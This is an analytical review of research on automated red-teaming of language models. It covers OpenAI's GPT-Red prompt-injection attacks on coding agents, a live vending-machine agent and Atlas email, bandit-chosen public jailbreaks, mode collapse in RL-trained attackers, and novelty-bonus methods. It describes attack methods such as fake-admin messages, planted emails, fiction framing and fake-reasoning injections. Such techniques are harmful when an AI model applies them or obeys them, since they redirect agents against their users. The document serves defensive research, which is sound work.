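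In a smaller test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. GPT-5.5 had the same tools and made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but it stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. OpenAI ran each attacker three times, so the result doesn't rest on a single lucky run, but ten scenarios is still a small sample.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. The agent talks to customers on Slack and can change prices and order stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation in which it could send messages and watch the agent's tool calls. Its goals were to get the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

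After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three against the live agent. Its attack included false information that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July 2026.

The trial shows that an attack developed in a simulation can also work on a real product. However, it tested only one machine, and the simulation closely matched the real system. A customer trying to get snacks cheaply would have to build a similar simulation or practise on the machine itself, where somebody might notice.

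According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, though only in simulated tool calls.

### How much safer GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then set GPT-Red against it in the rebuilt challenge. Fewer than 4% of its attempts worked.

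This figure isn't directly comparable with the 84% against GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack. The rate below 4% is an average over attempts, so an attacker who can keep trying has a better chance of succeeding than that, unless the successes all come from a few easy scenarios.

The order of training also favoured GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the test, GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but its weights had not been trained against that model. Nasr and colleagues argue that a fair test of a defence lets the attacker move second. Training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 would come closer to such a test.

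OpenAI made some of its other tests deliberately hard. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back whole datasets and all tasks in which an agent writes code. The share of attacks GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% on all these tests and reached 89% on the best one. This is a large improvement against attacks it hadn't seen in training, but at least a tenth of them still worked on every test.

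GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the challenge, once a person had corrected one grading mistake. Those attacks were written for older models, so this result mostly shows that GPT-5.6 can resist a fixed list of old attacks. Fake-reasoning attacks are a more informative test, because GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of a set from an attacker that specialised in them. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the same set.

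Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved", but they say their challenge results overstate the danger from real attackers because the tests leave out the safeguards around a finished product. They also mention errors and ambiguity in the grading. GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so the results are most informative about text injections.

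### What GPT-Red knows

OpenAI describes GPT-Red's threat model as realistic. The limits on what GPT-Red may change are mostly realistic, but it often has more information than an outsider would.

After a practice attack, a learned attacker sometimes sees everything the target did and often sees token likelihoods, which show how probable each piece of the target's output was. Suppose the target has a one-in-a-million chance of sending a private file, and a new wording raises this to one in 10,000. An attacker with likelihoods could notice the hundredfold improvement after a few queries. Someone who sees only the target's actions would see it behave properly with both wordings and would need about 10,000 tries with the new one, on average, to get one success.

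Likelihoods help an attacker find an attack, but using the attack doesn't require them. Once the attack text exists, an outsider who might never have found it can still copy it onto a web page.

The user's message is different because an attack can depend on it. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the injected text is written to look like the target's own reasoning and repeats the user's question almost word for word. A stranger who edits a web page doesn't know that question. They might guess it closely enough on a page with one obvious purpose, such as a train timetable, but on a general page they would need an injection that works for many different requests. OpenAI could test whether GPT-Red's attacks meet this requirement by having it write one injection and trying it with dozens of requests that might lead an agent to the same page.

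For direct injections, the attacker can see the developer's instructions it has to break. Outsiders usually have to guess these instructions or trick the model into revealing them.

The paper compares attackers with and without practice on the target, but it doesn't show how much worse GPT-Red would do without likelihoods or the user's message. If it would do only slightly worse, the objection matters little in practice, but if it would do much worse, many of its successes are attacks that outsiders would struggle to find or use.

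### Does extra access make up for smaller numbers?

OpenAI had already given a reason for this kind of access in December 2025, when it described an earlier attacker for the agent in its Atlas web browser. The agent can click, type and send email on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator, which returned the target's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revised and retested the draft several times before submitting a final version.

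OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders. It calls this an "asymmetric advantage" that makes its own attacker more likely to find a weakness before real adversaries do.

Seeing why each attempt failed lets a single learned attacker get more out of each try. This advantage matters because real adversaries are more numerous and have more time. If 1,000 strangers each rehearse an injection 300 times, they make 300,000 attempts, and only one person has to succeed and share the result. A developer has to find the same weakness before release, perhaps within a few weeks.

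Extra access also makes a failed search more reassuring. If an attacker with access to the developer's instructions and the target's likelihoods still can't break the target, a similar attacker with less information probably can't either. A success is harder to interpret, because it might depend on information that outsiders don't have. OpenAI's realism problem therefore affects GPT-Red's 84% result more than it affects GPT-5.6's low failure rates.

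But giving an attacker more information doesn't fully replace having many people attack. Likelihoods help an attacker improve an idea it already has, while a thousand people may bring ideas that it would never try. The evidence so far doesn't show how much information would make up for the missing people. OpenAI reports that the Atlas attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, so the search added something, though that result doesn't show whether the attacker also found the strategies that the humans had.

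The Atlas attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. A stranger could send such an email, so the attack needs no special access once it is written. OpenAI used the attacker's discoveries to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users. But the post gives no success rates and doesn't set out validity rules like GPT-Red's, so it is weaker evidence than the later paper.

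### An attacker with no special access

The other extreme is someone with no skill who picks from published jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) gave this imaginary user 70 known jailbreaks and 15 open-weight models.

Nobody knows in advance which jailbreak suits which model. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on each of 9,036 practice requests would take about 630,000 queries. The researchers instead used a bandit algorithm, which needs 9,036 queries because it tries one jailbreak per request. It checks whether each answer was harmful and gradually chooses the successful jailbreaks more often. The researchers then tested what it had learned on 1,239 new requests.

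With up to five jailbreaks per request, the best algorithms got harmful answers to as many as 97% of the requests, averaged across the models. But the models gave harmful answers to about 44% with no jailbreak, and one popular jailbreak alone raised this to 73%, so much of the 97% reflects weak models or easy requests. The algorithm helped most where popular jailbreaks failed. With one try per request on gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 6% for that popular jailbreak.

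The "average Jane" user learns only whether an answer was harmful, which is close to what an ordinary customer can see. But she also needs a program that sends thousands of forbidden requests and another model to grade the answers. A company that monitors its chatbot might well block her account before she finished.

She could avoid this by practising on a model at home. When the researchers trained the algorithm on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, its choices worked 87% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter version, only two percentage points less than when it trained on the larger model itself. Choices learned on a small Llama model did less well against a commercial system, xAI's Grok, succeeding 21% of the time in a small trial. Shukla and colleagues found that the results against Grok varied with the model's settings and even the time of day.

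An attacker like this measures how exposed a model is to techniques that anyone can look up. It does this better than a fixed list because it adapts to each model, but it can't discover a new technique.

The table compares these attackers with the stranger from the first section, who can edit one web page.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it can change | How many tries it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
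| GPT-Red, planting injections | The user's latest message and the original text; sometimes the target's full run, and often likelihoods | One tool response or some unprivileged files | A limited number of practice queries, then one final attack |
| GPT-Red, against the vending machine | A description of the system and the simulated agent's tool calls | Its own messages to the agent | Many in simulation before the live attack |
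| Atlas attacker | The target's full reasoning and actions | Content the agent reads, such as an email | Several simulated runs, then one final attack |
| Unskilled user with known jailbreaks | Whether each answer was harmful | The user's message, using one of 70 jailbreaks | 9,036 practice queries, then one to five per request |
| Stranger with one web page | What the agent does in the stranger's own account | The words on that page | Perhaps hundreds of rehearsals, or far more with an automated tool |

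A developer can use more than one of these sets of limits, for example by letting an attacker search first with full access and then with only what an outsider would see. If both searches find the same weakness, the developer should fix it quickly, because outsiders could plausibly find it too. A weakness that only the full-access search finds is less urgent, unless the finished attack is easy to copy and likely to leak.

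## Why does an attacker rewarded only for success repeat itself?

Training on success alone narrows the range of techniques an attacker uses because each update strengthens the attacks that worked, and most of those came from techniques the attacker already used often. Suppose an attacker makes 16 attempts at one goal. Ten use technique A, and 6 of those succeed. The other 6 attempts use other techniques, and 2 of those succeed. With 8 successes in 16 attempts, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure an advantage of −1.

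The attempts with A add up to +2 (6 successes minus 4 failures), and the other attempts add up to −2 (2 minus 4). The update therefore tends to make A more common and the other techniques rarer, even though those techniques work a third of the time and a developer would want to know about them.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how such a lead grows for a simplified learner that chooses directly among a few outcomes. Applied to this example, their equation becomes

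change in ln(share of A / share of the others) = k × (A's total − the others' total)

where k is the size of the learning step. If k is 0.1, the gap of 4 points in round 1 raises the logarithm by 0.4, which makes the ratio of A to the others about 1.5 times as large. The table continues the example on average, assuming that A keeps working 60% of the time and the others 33%.

| Round | Attempts with A | Other attempts | Successes with other techniques | Overall success rate |
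|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 52% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 5 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 10 | 14.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 58% |
| 20 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 59% |

By round 10, about a third of the groups contain no attempt with a technique other than A, so training on them can't reinforce one. The shift toward A slows down because GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, and by then nearly every attempt in the group uses A. But nothing in the reward reverses the shift. A developer who watches only the success rate sees steady improvement.

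### Equally good techniques

A technique can come to dominate without being better than its rivals. Suppose 5 of 16 attempts use technique A, 3 use technique B, and all 8 succeed, while the other 8 are botched and fail. A's total is +5 and B's is +3. Both techniques become more common as botched attempts become rarer, but A gains more, and with the same learning step the ratio of A to B rises from 1.67 to 2.04. Once every attempt in a group succeeds, the attacker learns nothing from that group, so B cannot catch up.

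Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a success-only objective gives the same score to a model that always produces one correct answer and to a model that spreads its answers evenly over all the correct ones. They study mathematics problems with several valid solutions, but success-only attackers use the same objective. In a small test where three correct outputs were equally likely at the start, GRPO amplified whichever one happened to appear most often in the early samples. An attacker may therefore settle on a technique partly by chance.

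A technique that becomes rare also tends to stay rare. If an attacker uses it in 1% of attempts, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain it, and the attacker can't learn from the other 85% that it works. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly proves that the more likely a correct answer is at the start, the more likely training is to reinforce it, and the larger the gain.

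A small KL penalty does little to prevent this. If training reached the exact optimum of the formula R − β · KL, the probability of each attack would be proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/β), where R is its average reward. Tava sets β to 0.005. At that value, if one attack works one percentage point more often than another, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. A ten-point difference multiplies it by about 485 million. If two attacks work equally well, the penalty only preserves the starting model's preference between them, however strong it was. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that weak penalties and equal rewards are common and lead to concentrated results.

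### AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft saw this narrowing with AdvGRPO, a method that trains an attacker and then trains it together with its target. Their best attacker, trained from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, got harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for about 90% of the requests on two standard lists. But when they read a sample of attacks from a single-message version, they found that nearly all the attacks presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

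They tried two ways of keeping the attacker's choice of words more random. One was an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for staying uncertain about its next word. The other, called OPEFO, rebalances each update so that this uncertainty doesn't fall. They then had each attacker write eight attacks per request and measured the embedding distance between them, which is how far apart the texts are after a model converts them to vectors.

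| Attacker | Attack success rate | Average distance between attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.9% | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus lowered the attacker's success rate by ten percentage points and added little variety. The attacker now sometimes wrote about a documentary, a screenplay or a training course instead of a novel, but it still put the harmful request inside an innocent fictional or professional scenario. A slightly larger bonus made its output incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the attacker's choice of strategy, so making its wording more random doesn't prevent it.

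The repetition may also have limited how much the target improved by training against this attacker. After training, the target gave harmful answers to 4.7% of the requests on HarmBench, a standard test, down from 18.8%. Its rate on "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, an old family of prompts in which the user asks a model to play a character without rules, fell from 39.3% to 24%. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the target still performed poorly on these jailbreaks, and suggest that the narrow range of attacks it trained on may explain this.

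AdvGRPO's attacker also earned points for coherence, for sticking to its goal and for following written instructions about strategy, so some of the sameness could come from those instructions rather than from the reward for success. Padmakumar and colleagues used a different reward and found a milder version of the problem. On average, successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied than those from their best trained attackers.

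### Tava's three runs

Tava tried to reproduce the AdvGRPO result with success as the only reward and no advice about strategy. The attacker was again a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. Twice in each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and learned from the results. The target then trained on up to 64 of the successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds and so included 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

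After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests and calculated its Attack Diversity Retention (ADR):

ADR = (sum over requests of the average distance between the trained attacker's attacks) / (the same sum for the untrained attacker)

The distances are embedding distances between pairs of attacks on the same request. In the first run, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143 by the last update, an ADR of about 0.64. An ADR of 1 means that the attacker has kept all its original spread. *CoFiBreak* (2026) notes that embedding distance depends on what an attack asks for as well as how it asks. Comparing only attacks on the same request avoids this problem.

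Tava decided in advance to count a run as having lost diversity only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its ADR was below 0.75. All three runs met this standard at the final check, on a fresh set of attacks.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at the final check | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR when comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, untrained → final check | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
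| Share of successes using a story or hypothetical, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Diversity rose before it fell. In run 1, ADR jumped to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. Tava doesn't explain the rise, but the attacker may have been changing habits. Most of the untrained attacker's few successes asked for the harmful content in another format, such as a list or a translation, while most of the late ones used a story or hypothetical. An attacker switching habits will use both for a while, so its attacks will be more varied than before or after the switch. A developer who checked diversity only in the first few rounds could conclude that training had improved it.

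Success generally kept rising as diversity fell. By the end of all three runs, at least one of eight attacks worked on each of the 26 requests. But first-attempt success in run 1 fell from 92% at the eighth round to 85% at the twelfth.

Some of the fall in ADR comes from the attacks getting longer. They grew in every run, roughly doubling in two, and longer texts tend to lie closer together even before training. Comparing attacks of similar length raises the final figures to about 0.7, and two of the three confidence intervals then extend well above 0.75. Tava also chose to stop after seeing that diversity had fallen, which makes the formal statistics look somewhat better than they should.

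ADR also doesn't measure the number of techniques an attacker uses. In run 3, the final successes were spread over four kinds of attack, with none above 32%, yet ADR fell as far as in run 1, where one kind dominated. Attacks can become more alike within each technique while the mix of techniques stays broad. Attackers can also vary their wording around a few strategies, as *PIPETTE* (2026) describes (a later section covers collapse at the level of technique).

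### Six possible causes

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared three new runs from the same starting point to find where the narrowing starts. In one, the attacker and target both learned, as before. In another, the target stayed fixed. In the third, both learned, but the attacker's learning rate was halved.

| | Both learn | Fixed target | Half learning rate |
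|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Share of attacks that succeed, after 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Share of attacks that succeed, after 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Tava had listed six possible causes and what each would predict. The runs, together with records from the earlier three, gave these results:

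| Possible cause | What Tava found |
|---|---|
| The target learns to block some attacks, leaving fewer that work | Not needed: the attacker narrowed even sooner against a fixed target |
| Some attacks simply work more often than others | Present in every run, for unknown reasons |
| The reward reinforces successful attacks, so the attacker repeats them | Fits most of the evidence, but not directly tested |
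| Each update uses only 512 attacks, which might be an unusual selection | Ruled out: the selected attacks were as varied as the rest |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | Ruled out as the main cause: the attacker narrowed with small updates too |
| The measure reacts to something other than variety | Partly true: longer attacks explain some of the fall |

A learning target seems to delay the narrowing, by about six updates in this comparison. The difference between an ADR of 0.496 with a fixed target and 0.891 with a learning one had almost gone by the end. The 0.891 was also unusually high, since the three earlier runs with a learning target had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at the same stage. A delay fits with the GPT-Red experiments, in which self-play against a single learning target often ended in mode collapse.

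The lower learning rate also looks better in the table than it should. After 12 updates, the attacker trained with it had kept nearly all its diversity but had learned very little. When Tava compared the runs at points where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, ADR averaged 0.75 with the lower learning rate and 0.93 with the normal one.

The evidence for the second cause comes from comparing each new attack with the most similar one the attacker had written for the same request in the previous iteration. If the earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. This held both with a fixed target and just after a learning target had updated. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general, so an attacker that imitates its successes imitates a narrower set of texts.

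The takeover is clearest in the attacks' first four words. In the run where both models learned, the most common opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% in the last four of the 24 iterations. Late in training, attacks with the common opening worked 62% of the time, and attacks with other openings worked 52% of the time. As in the worked example, the alternatives nearly disappeared because they worked somewhat less often, though often enough to matter.

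### What Tava leaves unproved

Tava concludes that the narrowing appears to start with the success-only reward. In this account, some attacks have a lasting advantage, GRPO gives them positive scores, and the update makes similar attacks more common in the next round. If that is right, training the target or lowering the learning rate can only change when the attacker narrows, and preventing the narrowing requires a different reward.

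The weakest part of this account is the claim that a positive score makes the attacker write more of the same attack. Tava didn't measure how likely the attacker was to write a fixed set of attacks before and after each update. The indirect evidence is mixed. In the three earlier runs, over-representation among the successes barely predicted whether a kind of attack would become more common in the next iteration (the correlations were 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). The correlations were higher in the newer runs, from 0.30 to 0.65.

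Each new condition also had only one run, and runs differed a lot by chance. The fixed-target run and the run where both models learned had identical settings for the first two attacker updates, because the target had not yet learned anything, but their ADRs already differed by 0.16 after the second update.

One classifier judged every attack, and no person checked its decisions, so it is unclear why the successful attacks did better. The target may really be weak against requests for stories, or the classifier may be too quick to label dark stories harmful. In the second case, the attacker has partly learned to elicit stories that the classifier wrongly flags. Having a second judge assess the same attacks would help to separate these explanations.

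ADR also depends on a single embedding model. When Tava instead measured how many three-word sequences the attacks shared, diversity didn't fall at all. But diversity by that measure was near its maximum throughout, because even similar attacks rarely share three words in a row, so the result is weak evidence either way. A second embedding model would be a better check.

Tava didn't try changing the reward, which would be the most direct test. Sinha and colleagues changed it for a learner on a grid with four equally good regions. Ordinary GRPO ended up in one region, even with a bonus for exploring. When they divided each reward by how often that outcome had appeared in the group, the learner covered all four. This supports Tava's explanation, although covering four regions of a grid is far easier than covering the ways to attack a language model.

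### Short commands instead of persuasion

A narrow attacker could still be useful if it settled on the attack people are most likely to use, but *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it will. The paper's attacker, Slingshot, plays an outsider talking to someone else's AI agent. The agent can use tools such as email and banking, while Slingshot can only send messages. Slingshot tries to get the agent to do something it would normally refuse, such as handing over personal data, and a program checks whether the agent made the forbidden tool call.

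Slingshot started as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the agent ran on a 32-billion-parameter one. Nellessen and Kachman trained Slingshot on 70 tasks without showing it any successful attacks, then tested it on 41 harder ones. Its success rate per attempt on the harder tasks rose from 1.7% before training to 67%. On the tasks it could solve at all, it needed 1.3 attempts on average, down from 52.

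The attacker learned to write short orders in the style of a system instruction, usually about 70 tokens long. The researchers had expected elaborate social engineering, in which an attacker wins trust and invents a plausible reason for the request. Separate training runs produced variations on the short orders, including one that followed the order with a string of upbeat corporate phrases. Letting the attacker send up to three messages instead of one raised its peak success rate during training only from 73% to 77%.

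Slingshot's reward depended on more than success. It could earn 1 point for success and up to 1 more if a judge model considered its strategy coherent. The training program then halved the total if the agent had refused at any point, and multiplied it by 0.4 if the agent had ended the conversation. An attacker that succeeded by persuading the agent after a refusal would therefore earn 1 point with full marks for coherence, while one that succeeded immediately with an equally coherent command would earn 2. These penalties may have discouraged persuasion, which often has to overcome an initial refusal.

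The commands also seem to exploit weaknesses of particular models. Slingshot succeeded 56% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the untrained model already succeeded 41% of the time with a plain prompt that gave no advice on attacking. Against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, training made the attacker worse, and the trained attacker succeeded at most 1% of the time. An attacker that had learned to persuade might have worked better against other models, but the experiment doesn't test this.

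Slingshot's attacks are realistic in the sense that a real adversary could easily type such short commands, but they are a poor guide to how an agent would cope with a patient con artist. People do attack with blunt orders. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were of this kind, although their search was designed to find orders. The story-based jailbreaks in the Microsoft experiments are also a familiar human tactic.

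The larger difference from human attackers is in variety. When one person keeps using a favourite trick, other people are trying different ones, but a collapsed attacker makes thousands of attempts with much the same idea. Even if a human would use the same attack, the developer learns about only one kind of adversary, and the model, the judge and the penalties may have influenced which kind more than the behaviour of real adversaries did.

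## What does a curiosity or novelty bonus change?

A novelty bonus is extra reward for an attack that differs from earlier ones, so a trick earns less as the attacker repeats it. The idea comes from work on "curiosity" in reinforcement learning, where a learner may have to explore for a long time before it receives any reward. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version, in which a neural network predicts what will happen next and the learner receives the prediction error as a reward. An unfamiliar situation is hard to predict, so the reward is large at first and shrinks on later visits as the predictions improve. With text, it is simpler to keep a record of past attacks and compare each new one with them.

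### The curiosity formula

Hong and colleagues brought this kind of bonus to red teaming in 2024. Their attacker maximises the average of

R − β · KL + 0.01 · E + W + M

R is the success score and KL is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, as before. E is an entropy bonus, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the attacker gave to the text it wrote. An attack it had a 1% chance of writing earns an E of 4.6, while one it had a 50% chance of writing earns 0.7. W rewards new wording, and falls as the attack shares more short runs of words with earlier attacks. M rewards new meaning, and rises with the average embedding distance between the new attack and the earlier ones. A close paraphrase of an old attack can therefore score well on W but not on M.

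The entropy bonus doesn't take earlier attacks into account. An attacker could keep choosing at random among the same five attacks, and the entropy bonus (E) would stay the same while the novelty terms for wording (W) and meaning (M) fell. When Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately, the entropy bonus slightly increased variety of meaning but not variety of wording. The two novelty terms increased variety more, and all three terms together increased it most.

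They compared this attacker with one trained by plain reinforcement learning. Both attackers were GPT-2, a model with only 137 million parameters. In one task, the attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review to make another GPT-2 continue it with something toxic. The two attackers succeeded about equally often, but the curious one wrote more varied attacks. In the other task, the attackers wrote instructions for two chatbots, and the curious one did better on both success and variety. The paper prints nine of the plain attacker's prompts for one of these chatbots, Dolly, and eight of them ask for the difference between two groups of people.

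The attacker succeeded more with the bonus, even though the bonus rewards something other than success. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective instructions were hard to find in this task, so the attacker benefited from exploring more.

Hong and colleagues also tried the curious attacker on a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies, and they report 196 prompts that succeeded. But some of the published examples look like mistakes by the toxicity classifier. One prompt asks for the most important thing a child can do for a parent. The model politely replies that the question makes no sense, and the classifier gives that reply an 85% chance of being toxic. In a small trial, 16 people made 100 attempts on the same model, and none scored above 50%. The researchers see this as a strength of automated attackers. But the difference may only be that the people were trying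 to get toxic text, while the attacker had learned to get replies that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic.

### How much should novelty count?

Suppose that an attacker can write three kinds of text. A familiar trick works 60% of the time and has a novelty score of 0.1. A fresh trick works 30% of the time and has a novelty score of 0.6. Nonsense never works, but its novelty score is 0.9. If the reward is the success rate plus λ times the novelty score, the average rewards are:

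| Weight on novelty (λ) | Familiar trick | Fresh trick | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.61** | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | **0.72** | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.50 | **1.80** |

Training favours the fresh trick only when the bonus has a weight between 0.6 and 1. At a weight of 0.1, the bonus changes almost nothing and training still favours the familiar trick, while at a weight of 2, training favours nonsense.

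A trick's novelty also fades with use. At a weight of 0.7, the familiar trick becomes the better choice again once the fresh trick's novelty score has dropped from 0.6 to about 0.53. The attacker would then use both, which is what the designer wants. But at any weight above 0.75, nonsense earns more reward than the familiar trick, so it takes over once the fresh trick has become familiar. Nonsense loses hardly any novelty, because there is always more of it. Therefore, only weights between 0.6 and 0.75 keep working.

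This range also depends on the target. If the target improves and both tricks work half as often, a weight of 0.7, which suited the old target, now rewards nonsense most, giving it 0.63 compared with 0.57 for the fresh trick and 0.37 for the familiar one. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments, but they acknowledge that the right weights may depend on the model and the task.

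*CoFiBreak* directly tests the weight on 30 harmful requests, with five attacks on each. At a weight of 0.25, at least one attack worked on every request. At 0.7, the setting used for the paper's main results, at least one worked on 28 requests, and at 1.5, on only 22.

One remedy is to give a novelty bonus only when the attack succeeds well enough. In the worked example, nonsense would then get no reward, whatever the bonus's weight. CoFiBreak uses this rule. Removing it raised diversity from 0.26 to 0.32, the highest of any version tested, but lowered first-attempt success from 67% to 41%, the lowest.

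Another remedy is to change the diversity reward's weight over time. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which studies reasoning problems rather than attacks, caps the diversity reward and gradually lowers its weight. It does this because a model can earn that reward far more easily than the reward for solving a hard problem. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) rewards both diversity and keeping to the requested goal in an early exploration stage.

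### DiveR-CT: success as a threshold

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that developers shouldn't maximise the success score at all. A reply that the judge scores at 0.96 for harm is hardly more useful to a developer than one at 0.83, and the judge is too imprecise for the difference to mean much. Their attacker instead solves this problem:

maximise novelty, provided that the average harm score is at least d

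The designer chooses d, the target for average success. During training, the weight on success rises when the average is below d and falls when it is above, so the attacker can optimize more for variety once it exceeds the target. The method handles readability the same way, as a standard to meet.

DiveR-CT also measures the attacker's novelty differently. Hong and colleagues compare each attack with the average of all earlier ones, which barely moves once the record is long. Suppose the record holds 10,000 attacks and the attacker finds an odd one whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. After 100 exact repeats, its average similarity to the record is only 0.109, so the attacker keeps collecting nearly the full bonus for the same text. DiveR-CT compares each attack with only the 16 most similar earlier ones. After 16 repeats, these are all copies, so the similarity is 1.

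Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on a small GPT-2 chatbot. They lowered the curiosity method's weight on success to bring its success rates close to DiveR-CT's at each level. The diversity figures cover only successful attacks, and higher figures mean more varied attacks.

| Method | Attack success rate (all attacks) | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
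| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity, less weight on success | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Curiosity, even less weight | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Adding any novelty bonus brings by far the largest gain. DiveR-CT improves on the curiosity bonus at every level, but by much less. Accepting a success rate of 49% instead of 87% also adds little variety of meaning, raising it only from 0.38 to 0.40.

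Part of DiveR-CT's advantage comes from the 16-neighbour rule rather than the threshold. When Zhao and colleagues added this rule to the curiosity method, the diversity of meaning among its attacks rose from about 0.36 to 0.39 at a success rate of 48%, close to DiveR-CT's 0.40.

The threshold matters more when the target is harder. Against chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the curiosity method's success rate dropped sharply at its usual weights, much as in the worked example. DiveR-CT could still maintain a chosen success rate because its weight adjusts. Its success rate also fell less when a second classifier, not used in training, judged the attacks. The plain attacker's success rate fell a long way in this test because many of its successes had depended on quirks of the classifier used in training. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the chatbot to refuse each method's attacks, and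 the version trained on DiveR-CT's attacks resisted other red-team tests best.

Because the threshold applies to the average, an attacker with d at 0.5 can still write many attacks that fail. These failures use up queries, but a developer can discard them afterwards.

Zheng and colleagues reimplemented five attackers on shared code, which removes small programming differences that can decide such comparisons. DiveR-CT again beat curiosity and plain reinforcement learning. But both the attacker and the target were GPT-2, and no method scored above 0.5 on the study's combined measure of toxicity and diversity.

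### Varied goals first, then varied styles

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gets much of the variety in its attacks from a step before training. The researchers asked a language model for hundreds of different goals, such as making the target include a certain link or urge the user to exercise. Each goal came with its own yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the reply urges daily exercise, so an attacker that keeps making the target talk about exercise gets no reward when its goal is the link.

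The attacker also receives a simple example attack for its goal and gets a higher reward if its first attempt is close to that example. The examples rarely work, but they differ from one another, so staying close to them keeps the attacks varied.

Beutel and colleagues still found that attacks with different goals often followed the same pattern. They therefore had the attacker make five attempts in a row at each goal and showed it its earlier attempts and whether they had worked. From the second attempt on, they gave it a larger reward the more an attempt differed from the most similar earlier one.

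Measurements in *CoFiBreak* show that an ordinary embedding captures differences in technique poorly. With one embedding model, attacks with the same request and technique had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the technique lowered this only to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. Beutel and colleagues identify the directions in the embedding space that distinguish the goals and remove them from each vector. They treat the remainder as the attack's style and reward differences in it.

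Finally, they multiply the rewards instead of adding them:

reward = success × closeness to the example × difference in style × shortness

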